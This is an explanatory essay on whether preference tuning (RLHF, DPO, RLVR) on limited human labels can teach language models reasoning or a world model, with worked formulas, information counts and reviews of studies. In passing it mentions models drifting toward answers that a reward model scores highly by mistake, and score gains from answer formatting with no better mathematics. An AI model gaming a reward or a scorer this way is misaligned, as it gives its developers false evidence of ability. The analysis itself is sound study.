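# Whether preference fine-tuning on modest human-labelled data can teach reasoning and a world model

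## The question, the argument and the methods involved

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Preference tuning is a much smaller, later stage. People compare answers that the model has written and mark the better one, and engineers then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. One common view is that, because there are so few human comparisons relative to the pretraining text, preference tuning can only bring out what the model learned in pretraining. On this view, the ability to reason through a problem in several steps and a coherent model of how the world is and how it changes must both come from pretraining.

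An early version of the argument came with InstructGPT, the first product for which OpenAI used the method. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the tuning "unlocks" abilities that the underlying model already had, but has limited capacity to teach new ones because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining took. OpenAI offered this as one way of thinking about the process, without an experiment to support it.

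### From raw text to answers

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) to make that token slightly more probable. The program repeats this process trillions of times.

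The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, whether or not the user wants that. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then drifts to the governor of Florida, a deadline in gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later training stages, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models had the fact but differ in how they respond to the prompt.

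Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the first part of that change. The model still trains on next-token prediction, but the text now consists of prompts with good answers to imitate. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them write demonstrations, which gave a training set of about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

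For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into preference pairs. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the better answer. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that labellers choose among the answers on offer, which are sometimes all wrong, so the answer labelled better may still be incorrect. Two InstructGPT labellers preferred the same answer about 73% of the time.

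### One preference pair, from label to update

A school problem from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) serves as an example. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. How many cookies does each person get?

Suppose an SFT model writes two answers. Answer A multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, multiplies 8 by 12 to get 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each. Answer B starts the same way but takes a dozen to be 10, so it gets 80 cookies and 5 each. A labeller prefers A. The dataset gains one line that records A as the winner and B as the loser but doesn't mark the step where B went wrong.

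In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first use such lines to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the resulting loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as

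$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning answer, $y_l$ the losing one, $D$ the dataset of pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over $D$. The reward model $r_\phi$ has parameters $\phi$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores A and B equally, it gives A a 50% chance of winning, and the loss on this pair is 0.69. If it scores A two points higher, the chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13.

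The language model then practises against the reward model. It writes fresh answers to Beth's problem and many others, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\ y\sim \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

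where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In this formula $D$ supplies only prompts. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The second term is the KL penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers that the tuned model writes; it is zero while the two models agree and grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets how much that parting costs. Without the penalty the model could wander off to odd answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake.

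This objective has an exact solution, which matters for the whole question:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$\pi^*$ is the ideal tuned model, $r$ is the reward and $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Ideal tuning multiplies the starting model's probabilities. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and answer A's reward is one point higher than answer B's, tuning multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so a model that wrote B twice as often as A would end up writing A about 11,000 times as often as B. But an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Real training is more limited still, because the algorithm learns only from answers the model writes, and a solution that turns up once in a billion attempts will never earn a reward. However, the formula treats each prompt separately,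 whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on easy problems might change what it does on hard ones.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last formula for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

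The one new symbol is $h(y)$, and the average again runs over the pairs in $D$. The fraction inside $h(y)$ is the factor by which an answer's probability has changed since tuning began. At the start it equals one for both answers, so its logarithm is zero and the loss on Beth's pair is again 0.69. Training pushes A's probability up and B's down. Once the logarithm has reached +2 for A and −3 for B, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the loss has fallen to 0.47. A and B share their opening line, and its contribution cancels exactly, so the push begins at the first token where they differ. It applies to every token after that, including those in B's correct division of 80 by 16.

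Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave the method its name, sets the reward at 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On Beth's problem, the program would extract the final number and compare it with 6, so a solution that reached 6 through two errors that cancel out would still get the full reward. Because nobody compares pairs of answers in RLVR, an improvement in a model's reasoning from this method does not show that preference labels could have done the same.

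### What counts as reasoning, and as a world model

Benchmarks measure multi-step reasoning by how often a model gets the final answer right on problems where each step depends on earlier ones. Three benchmarks come up repeatedly.

- GSM8K, the source of Beth's cookies, has 8,500 school problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, has 12,500 problems from high school competitions at five levels of difficulty.
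- AIME is an American invitational contest with 15 problems in three hours, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, as *TeamTR* (2026) sets out.

The scorer normally checks only the final answer, but writing out the steps helps the model get it right. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a six-billion-parameter model to give GSM8K answers without writing out a solution, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

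Scores on these tests quickly become outdated. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated that a model would need around $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% on MATH, but by the end of 2024 a Tülu 3 model with eight billion parameters scored 43.7%. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues have since retired competition problems from the active tests on their MathArena platform (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). On the research-level tests that replaced them, the top score rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in a year. Older scores are still useful for comparing two training methods within one study, but not for judging what models can do in late 2026.

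A world model is harder to define, and the most workable definition is based on how to test for one. Researchers can tell a language model that a ball is in a red box, that someone loads the box into a van, and that the van drives to Leeds. They can then ask where the ball is, what is in Leeds now that was not there before, and where the ball would be if the box had stayed behind. A model with an internal representation of the situation should give consistent answers however the questions are worded. Researchers can also look inside the network for a pattern of activity that tracks the ball's location, alter the pattern, and see whether the answers change to match. A high score on GSM8K is weak evidence of a world model.

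### Three meanings of "teach"

The claim that preference tuning teaches reasoning can mean three things. The strongest is that tuning creates the ability, so the tuned model solves kinds of problem that the base model could not. A weaker meaning, which researchers call elicitation, is that tuning makes an existing ability reliable. The base model could already solve the problem sometimes, and the tuned model solves it nearly every time. The weakest meaning is only that a benchmark score goes up, which can happen without any improvement in reasoning. For example, the MATH scorer reads whatever the model puts inside a "boxed" command, so a model that learns to box its answers gains points even if its mathematics is unchanged.

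Repeated attempts help to tell creation from reliability. The measure pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts. The usual estimate comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), and *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) gives it as

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

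where $n$ is the number of answers sampled for a problem, $c$ is how many of them are correct, $\binom{n}{k}$ counts the ways to pick $k$ answers out of $n$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over problems. The fraction is the chance that all $k$ picks are wrong. A model that gets 5 answers right out of 100 has a pass@1 of 5%, a pass@10 of about 42% and a pass@50 of about 97%.

If tuning raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@k at large k, it has probably only made the model more reliable. The two scores can even move in opposite directions. As Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on worked GSM8K solutions, its single-attempt score rose almost throughout, while its score over 100 attempts (their version of pass@k, called test@N) peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell. At large k, though, guessing can also produce a high score. AIME has only a thousand possible answers,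 so a program that guesses at random has a 63% chance of hitting the right one in a thousand tries.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument against preference tuning as a source of reasoning goes like this.

1. Preference datasets are small. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, and the sets behind Tülu 3, which relied heavily on AI judges, held around 300,000 pairs.
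2. The model has far more parameters than there are labels. The largest InstructGPT had 175 billion.
3. Multi-step reasoning and a world model require a great deal of information.
4. Therefore preference tuning cannot supply them, and they must come from pretraining.

The first premise is true. The second is also true but supports the argument less than it seems to, because tuning on the 33,000 rankings starts from a model whose 175 billion parameters already have values.

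The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is ambiguous. It could mean that reasoning takes a lot of information in total, which is surely true, or that the part still missing after pretraining is also large, which the conclusion requires. The blog essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which describes itself as speculative, draws this distinction for reinforcement learning in general. It argues that rewards carry little information but that all of it concerns success at the task, so training can produce behaviour close to the base model's but could never teach a language from scratch. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts much more emphasis on the scarcity of information, but also concedes that a limit on what a model could learn is not a measure of what it does learn. The experimental evidence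 is inconclusive too. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found that extra compute helps less in RLHF than in pretraining, but they suspect that inaccurate reward models or weak training algorithms are the cause.

Even if every premise holds, the argument only rules out creating an ability with a few thousand labels. That many might still be enough to make an existing but unreliable ability reliable.

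People often confuse this argument with a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first put forward in *LIMA*. They claim that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning the later tuning, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The hypothesis covers every kind of later tuning, and its first support came from supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the fair objection that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, so supporters and critics can argue while meaning different things by them.

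In the RLHF Book, Lambert rejects the hypothesis because reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can get a base model to write long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is a serious objection to a claim about all tuning, but a much weaker one to the argument about preference labels, because those results come from RLVR, which sets the reward by checking answers.

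## How much information preference labels carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A labeller who picks the better of two responses therefore supplies at most one bit, however long the responses are, and less if the choice was predictable. Adding up these bits gives an upper limit on the information that the labels in a dataset can contribute. InstructGPT is a good worked example because its developers published nearly all the numbers.

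### The bits in InstructGPT's rankings

Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts. Customers had submitted 26,584 of them and labellers had written the rest. Each ranking covered four to nine answers. There are $K!$ ways to order $K$ answers ($K$ times $K-1$ and so on down to 1), so a full ranking carries at most $\log_2(K!)$ bits:

$$\log_2(4!)=\log_2 24\approx 4.6,\qquad \log_2(9!)=\log_2 362{,}880\approx 18.5$$

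The whole set could hold at most about 152,000 bits (19 kilobytes) if every prompt had four answers, or about 613,000 bits (77 kilobytes) if every prompt had nine. The true maximum is between these figures. Labellers could also mark ties, which raises the range to about 26 to 95 kilobytes.

Splitting the rankings into pairs makes the dataset look larger than this. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, and InstructGPT had between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less the ties. But once a labeller has put A above B and B above C, the pair of A and C adds no information. Ouyang and colleagues had a related problem when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. The reward model overfitted within a single pass, fitting the training answers at the expense of new ones. They solved this by training on all of a prompt's pairs together.

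The labels are also noisy, since two labellers agreed only 72.6% of the time. Suppose labellers share one underlying judgement and each reports it correctly with the same probability on every pair. To agree that often, each would have to be right about 84% of the time, and each label would carry only about 0.36 bits of information about the shared judgement. If instead all the disagreement came from pairs on which labellers chose at random, the average label would carry about 0.45 bits. In both cases, a label carries less than half a bit of information about what labellers have in common.

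### Compared with the parameters, the text and the compute

The largest InstructGPT's 175 billion parameters come to 5.3 million for every ranked prompt. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 350 gigabytes.

GPT-3, the model underneath InstructGPT, was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, according to the paper that introduced it, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Oxford AIGI estimates that a model can gain at most about 16 bits from each token, which is the information needed to pick one token from GPT-3's vocabulary of about 50,000. For most of the run the gain is about three bits per token, because a partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next. At three bits each, 300 billion tokens come to about 110 gigabytes, around 1.5 million times the most that the rankings could hold.

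Even the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning probably contained more information than the rankings. They averaged only 38 tokens on contractors' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts, but they totalled about 600,000 tokens.

| Stage of InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | Compute, in petaflop/s-days | Information on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,640 | about 110 gigabytes |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | about 230 kilobytes |
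| Reinforcement learning from the rankings | 60 | at most 77 kilobytes, ignoring ties |

The reinforcement learning stage took 1.6% as much compute as pretraining, and pretraining offered the model about 24,000 times as many bits per unit of compute. Most of this gap arises because the model has to write whole answers during reinforcement learning, 256,000 in this case, which uses compute without adding to the human judgements behind the scores.

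### Later and larger datasets

Other human preference datasets also carry little information. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) list 16,000 pairs for WebGPT, an OpenAI question-answering system, and 64,000 for an earlier summarisation project. They used 140,000 examples from Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which come to 17.5 kilobytes at one bit each. For Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, they list 2.9 million examples, or about 360 kilobytes at the same rate.

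Companies now keep most of this data private. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference. The balance of human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Still, a secret dataset seems unlikely to close the gap, since a company would need about 900 million comparisons to reach even a thousandth of GPT-3's pretraining information. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small, with deliveries spread over perhaps six weeks. Finer labels would help a little, since a choice on an eight-point scale can carry three bits, but engineers usually reduce it to a better-or-worse label before training the reward model.

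The number of labels may not be the main limit. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of data from four public datasets, starting from language models of 350 million to seven billion parameters. On the dataset where extra data helped most, doubling it raised accuracy by an average of 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. In one comparison, training on 10,000 examples from a safety dataset gave better results than training on 140,000 from Anthropic's dataset.

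Shen and colleagues also flipped 30% of the labels at random. This cuts the information in each label from one bit to about 0.12, yet the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Guessing gets half the pairs right, so these percentages overstate how well the models learned from the noisy labels. Still, many of them clearly performed well with far less information than the full dataset offered. A plausible explanation is that they could already distinguish most of the qualities that make an answer good, and the labels mainly showed which of those qualities to score.

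### Why the count is not a strict ceiling

The 77 kilobytes limit how much information the labels add, not how much a model can learn during preference tuning. If the starting model, the prompts, the answers and the random numbers used in training are all fixed, the final model depends only on the rankings. Ignoring ties, the rankings can then select one of at most $2^{613,000}$ final models. This bound doesn't limit how much the selected model differs from the starting one, because even a single bit can choose between two models that behave very differently.

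The bound also leaves out the information in the prompts and answers. InstructGPT's ranked prompts averaged 199 tokens and totalled 6.6 million, or about 2.5 megabytes at three bits per token. That is over 30 times the ceiling for the rankings. Preference tuning does not train the model to predict the prompts, so this information affects the model only indirectly, through the tasks it practises on.

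Answers can have a more direct effect, particularly in DPO, which trains on the text of both answers. At the same rate, a 200-token answer carries about 600 bits, compared with one for the label. If a skilled person or a stronger model wrote the winning answer, the model being trained might learn facts or solution methods from it, much as in supervised fine-tuning. Anthropic's labellers compared answers from one family of models, but some public datasets, such as OpenAssistant and Stanford Human Preferences, contain replies that people wrote. When DPO on such data improves reasoning, the cause may be imitation of good answers rather than the preference labels. If the model wrote both answers, their text contains little that it could not already produce.

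In RLHF, the reward model is another source of information. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had already been trained on nine public language datasets, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense. Its scores therefore reflected all its earlier training as well as the human rankings. The same reward model scored answers for every size of InstructGPT, so the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters, may have learned from the scores of a model almost five times its size.

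Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage to keep the model from getting worse at standard language tests. They used eight passages for every answer the model wrote, or about two million in total. Next-token prediction at this stage therefore also shaped the behaviour of the final InstructGPT models, to an unknown extent.

### Why a model can learn with more parameters than labels

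The argument's second premise is that parameters far outnumber labels. As with a few equations in many unknowns, many settings of the parameters will fit the labels perfectly, and most of them might do badly on new examples.

InstructGPT's reward model learned preferences that carried over to new labellers, even though it had about 180,000 parameters for every ranked prompt. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings of four and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labellers 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for labellers from the training groups. Overfitting was still a risk, and training for more than one pass over the data made the results worse, so the models were trained for only one.

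The explanation is that tuning starts from a pretrained model, so a useful adjustment may require only a small change. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how small. They froze the pretrained parameters and let training adjust only a short list of new numbers:

$$\theta^D=\theta_0^D+P(\theta^d)$$

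Here $\theta_0^D$ stands for the $D$ pretrained parameters and $\theta^d$ for the $d$ new numbers, which start at zero. $P$ is a fixed random rule that spreads any change in those numbers across all $D$ parameters. If $d$ is 200, training can move the model in only 200 random directions out of hundreds of millions. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest $d$ at which the model reaches 90% of the score it would get if training could change every parameter.

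RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019, reached 90% of its full fine-tuning performance with only 207 adjustable numbers on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. That test had about 3,700 training examples. A similar test with 363,000 pairs of questions required 774 numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues point out that 200 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. They call these figures crude upper estimates, since well-chosen directions for changing the model would probably require fewer numbers.

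They then trained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement throughout pretraining. The intrinsic dimension of all six tasks they tried kept falling, although the model never saw those tasks during pretraining. They also compared many existing models and found that larger ones generally had a lower intrinsic dimension, meaning they needed fewer adjustable numbers to learn a task. This counts against the second premise, under which a high ratio of parameters to labels should make learning harder.

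The result is encouraging for small datasets but is weaker evidence about reasoning. All the tasks involved classifying sentences, and 90% of the full score is a lenient target when a guess is often right. Harder tasks also had higher intrinsic dimensions. Producing a multi-step solution is harder than answering yes or no, and only tests on reasoning tasks can show whether it needs a much larger adjustment.

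### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* traces the argument from scarce information to a 2016 talk in which the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared learning to a cake. Learning to predict raw data was the bulk of the cake, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. The lecture applies the comparison to language models, with pretraining as the cake and RLHF as part of the cherry.

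The current version of the argument compares information per unit of compute. In pretraining, every token offers a few bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole answer and then receives at most one bit. Oxford AIGI notes that it gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time, and gets less when success is very rare or almost certain, because the result is easier to predict. With 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, the reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the rate is a hundred times lower. Even if developers used half of all training compute for reinforcement learning, rewards that supplied information at a ten-thousandth of the pretraining rate would contribute only about 0.01% of the total information.

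The gap between pretraining and tuning is also large if we measure how much each stage raises the chance of a correct answer. A model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would write a particular 50-token solution to the problem of Beth's cookies with a probability of one in $50{,}000^{50}$, or about $2^{-780}$. Allowing for a billion billion other correct wordings raises the chance of a correct answer to only about $2^{-720}$. Now suppose that the base model solves the problem once in a thousand attempts and the tuned model solves it nine times in ten. Counting each doubling of the probability as one bit, pretraining has added about 710 bits and tuning about 10. I made up these success rates for illustration, but others would give a similarly lopsided result.

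Yet those last 10 bits turn a model that is useless for this problem into a dependable one. Pretraining supplies nearly all the bits needed for the correct answer, but the number of bits each stage supplies is a poor measure of its practical value.

Some bits also matter far more than others. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is detail, such as the names of minor officials or the wording of forgotten comments. A general method can be much more compact. A working reinforcement learning program fits into about 500 lines of code, or perhaps 20 kilobytes, which is near the low end of the range for InstructGPT's rankings. If a learning algorithm can be that short, a habit of checking each step might be too.

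However, the script is short only because it relies on an existing programming language and large libraries, just as a short adjustment to a language model relies on pretraining. The comparison is also imperfect because a programmer chooses every character of a 20-kilobyte script for a purpose, while labellers who rank answers to assorted requests are not describing a method of reasoning. Their rankings could hold enough information to specify such a method, but that does not show that they do.

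In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Beren Millidge asks why reinforcement learning works so quickly when rewards carry so little information. It often takes a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or a few thousand training steps, and sometimes ten steps produce a strong gain. Millidge says that training the model to imitate its own successful answers works less well, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. Since the text is much the same in both cases, the difference must come from the training objective.

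Millidge argues that a reward concerns only success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction are noise for that purpose, such as those about an incidental word in the middle of a solution. Pretraining therefore stalls at a level of detail where the signal for a particular task is lost among the signals for other tasks, and reinforcement learning can quickly go further on that task. Millidge compares this to lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) late in pretraining, which reduces noise and abruptly improves the model.

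The same account explains why systems that learned Atari games from scratch needed enormous amounts of play. They had to learn everything from rewards, including how to see the screen. Developers of language models avoid this with "mid-training", a further round of next-token prediction on text that resembles the target tasks. It raises the success rate enough for rewards to become informative and leaves less for the model to learn through reinforcement learning.

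The essay offers no experiments of its own, but its account fits the intrinsic dimension results well. It is harder to apply to preference labels because Millidge assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. That is roughly true when a program checks a sum, but a preference label mixes correctness with tone, length and format, and labellers often disagree. Most of InstructGPT's rankings also had little to do with reasoning. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, and none of the ten categories was for mathematics or logic. If one prompt in ten called for several steps of reasoning, the rankings contained between 2 and 8 kilobytes of information about reasoning, without accounting for noise.

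## What comparisons cannot tell a learner about reasoning

The form of preference labels limits what they can teach, as does their number. A label records which of two answers is better but not by how much. Preferring a tidy solution to a rambling one therefore produces the same kind of label as preferring a right answer to a wrong one. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove that this missing information can make training go badly wrong even with unlimited, error-free labels.

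### Choosing among ready-made circuits

Zhao and colleagues describe a language model as a set of circuits and a router. Each circuit is a way of turning a query into a response. For example, one might solve a mathematics problem directly, while another backtracks, checking its steps and returning to an earlier one when something looks wrong. Pretraining supplies the circuits $S=\{s_1,\dots,s_m\}$. The router turns a query $q$ into an internal representation $z=\phi(q)$, then picks a circuit based only on $z$, using a rule $g$ that may be random. Post-training can change $\phi$ and $g$ but not $S$.

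Zhao and colleagues' model assumes that tuning cannot create an ability, based on evidence that post-training mostly selects abilities a language model already has. Their results therefore cannot support the claim that reasoning must come from pretraining. They test the weaker hope that preference labels can make a good existing strategy reliable.

A utility $u(q,r)$ measures how good response $r$ is to query $q$ overall, including its correctness and readability. The goal is the highest average utility over all queries. The labeller in this theory can compare any two circuits' responses to any query and always picks the one with higher utility. The learner sees only these choices, not the utilities. If it could see the utilities, even with some noise, ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually find the best router.

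### An election with three queries

Zhao and colleagues treat queries as voters and circuits as candidates. Suppose the router cannot tell three queries apart, so it must send them all to the same circuit. The direct strategy does perfectly on the first two and fails on the third, while a specialist strategy does the reverse. Backtracking gets all three right but loses a little utility because it is slow.

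| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Specialist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Backtracking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Backtracking has the highest total, but it loses under the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third. The direct strategy wins with 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 points. Backtracking comes second on every query and gets 3.

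Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that standard RLHF follows the Borda count when the reward model's input omits something that affects the labels. With the usual Bradley-Terry loss, unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and enough flexibility to fit any scores, the reward model ranks answers by their average chance of beating another answer. That chance is 4/6 for the direct strategy, 3/6 for backtracking and 2/6 for the specialist. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. If most users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, RLHF teaches the chatbot to leave the grants out, however much poorer users need them.

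A real reward model does take the query as input, but it would still score backtracking below the direct strategy overall. If it is trained only on error-free rankings, with a mild penalty on extreme scores, it gives each query's winner some score $a$, the middle answer zero and the loser $-a$. Over the three queries, the direct strategy totals $a$, backtracking zero and the specialist $-a$.

A better algorithm would not help either, because the same labels can arise in cases where different strategies are best. If backtracking had scored 0.1 on every query, the rankings would be the same, but its total would be 0.3 and the direct strategy would be the right choice.

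The loss depends on the router being unable to distinguish the third query from the others. A router that identified the third query could send it to the specialist and the others to the direct strategy, for a total of 3, and comparisons would be enough to train it to do so. The example therefore applies when a model can't predict which strategy a problem needs. That is plausible for backtracking, which is useful mainly for correcting mistakes the model did not predict.

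### The lower bound

The general theorem covers any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from comparisons alone. For each such combination there is some utility function for which

$$\frac{\max_{M^*}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[u(q,M^*(q))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[u(q,M(q))\big]}\ \ge\ \Omega\big(\sqrt{m}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model that the algorithm produces, $M^*$ ranges over every model that post-training could have reached, and $m$ is the number of circuits. $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times". The possible loss grows with the number of circuits that pretraining supplies.

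The proof fixes the rankings first and chooses the utilities afterwards. In an example with 100 circuits, 1,000 queries share one internal representation and are split into ten groups of 100. Queries in group 1 rank circuit 1 first, queries in group 2 rank circuit 2 first, and so on, with the remaining circuits in a fixed order. From these rankings, the algorithm chooses a mix of circuits, which must use at least one of the first ten no more than a tenth of the time. If that is circuit 7, the proof can give queries in group 7 a utility of 1 from circuit 7 and almost nothing from the others, while all other queries get about 0.01 from every circuit. Tiny differences keep the utilities consistent with the rankings. Always using circuit 7 would then earn about 100 + 9 = 109, about 5.7 times as much as the algorithm's mix, which earns at most about 10 + 9 = 19. With 10,000 circuits, 100 groups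 of 100 queries, and utilities of about 0.0001 in place of 0.01, the factor is about 51.

A router with many internal representations might separate the groups. Zhao and colleagues therefore show that some way of grouping the queries leaves the groups mixed under every router the model could learn. This works only if there are enough queries, and the full bound is

$$\Omega\left(\min\left\{\sqrt{m},\ \frac{|Q|}{\sqrt{|Q|\,(\log|\Phi|+|Z|)}+|Z|}\right\}\right)$$

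where $|Q|$ is the number of possible queries, $|Z|$ the number of internal representations and $|\Phi|$ the number of ways the model could learn to map one to the other. If there are as many representations as queries, the second term falls below one and the bound is empty. The square-root version assumes that queries far outnumber both circuits and representations. Whether this is true of real networks is hard to say, since their internal activity can differ for almost every prompt. The theorem also treats every query as equally likely.

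The theorem is also a worst-case result. The bad utility function depends on a grouping that no router could learn, whereas real problems that need the same strategy usually have something in common. The theorem rules out a guarantee that comparisons will always be enough, but it does not show that they fail for reasoning.

### Backtracking as the compromise candidate

Zhao and colleagues argue that reasoning is such a case, because careful strategies tend to do fairly well everywhere but lose many individual comparisons. To test how well two seven-billion-parameter models coped with damage to their own reasoning, they inserted the word "not" every 100 tokens as each model wrote. An ordinary instruction-tuned model's score fell from 40% to 28% on a set of 25 problems. A related model, trained on reasoning written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, stayed at 56%. They also found that the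 great majority of R1's own backtracking on ten problems corrected no error. R1 seems to backtrack routinely, which takes extra time on easy problems and helps on a few hard ones.

They then tested whether an annotator would rate an answer lower for backtracking. They took 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench, a broader benchmark that includes logic puzzles, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each. They kept only the correct answers and paired one that backtracked with one that did not. A stronger model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, stood in for the human labeller. It received either instructions close to those for InstructGPT's labellers or a minimal request to choose the better response. The table gives the percentage of its choices that favoured the answer without backtracking.

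| Test | LiveBench, InstructGPT-style | LiveBench, minimal | MATH, InstructGPT-style | MATH, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking answer against shortest direct one | 52 | 70 | 78 | 94 |
| Shortest answer of each kind | 56 | 70 | 72 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as judge | 74 | 78 | 72 | 78 |

The judge preferred direct answers in every version, including the one that reduced the difference in length, but the margin varied a lot. In the first LiveBench test, the judge chose backtracking 41% of the time and direct answers 52%, a difference of five or six pairs at most. Human labellers might also choose differently from Gemini.

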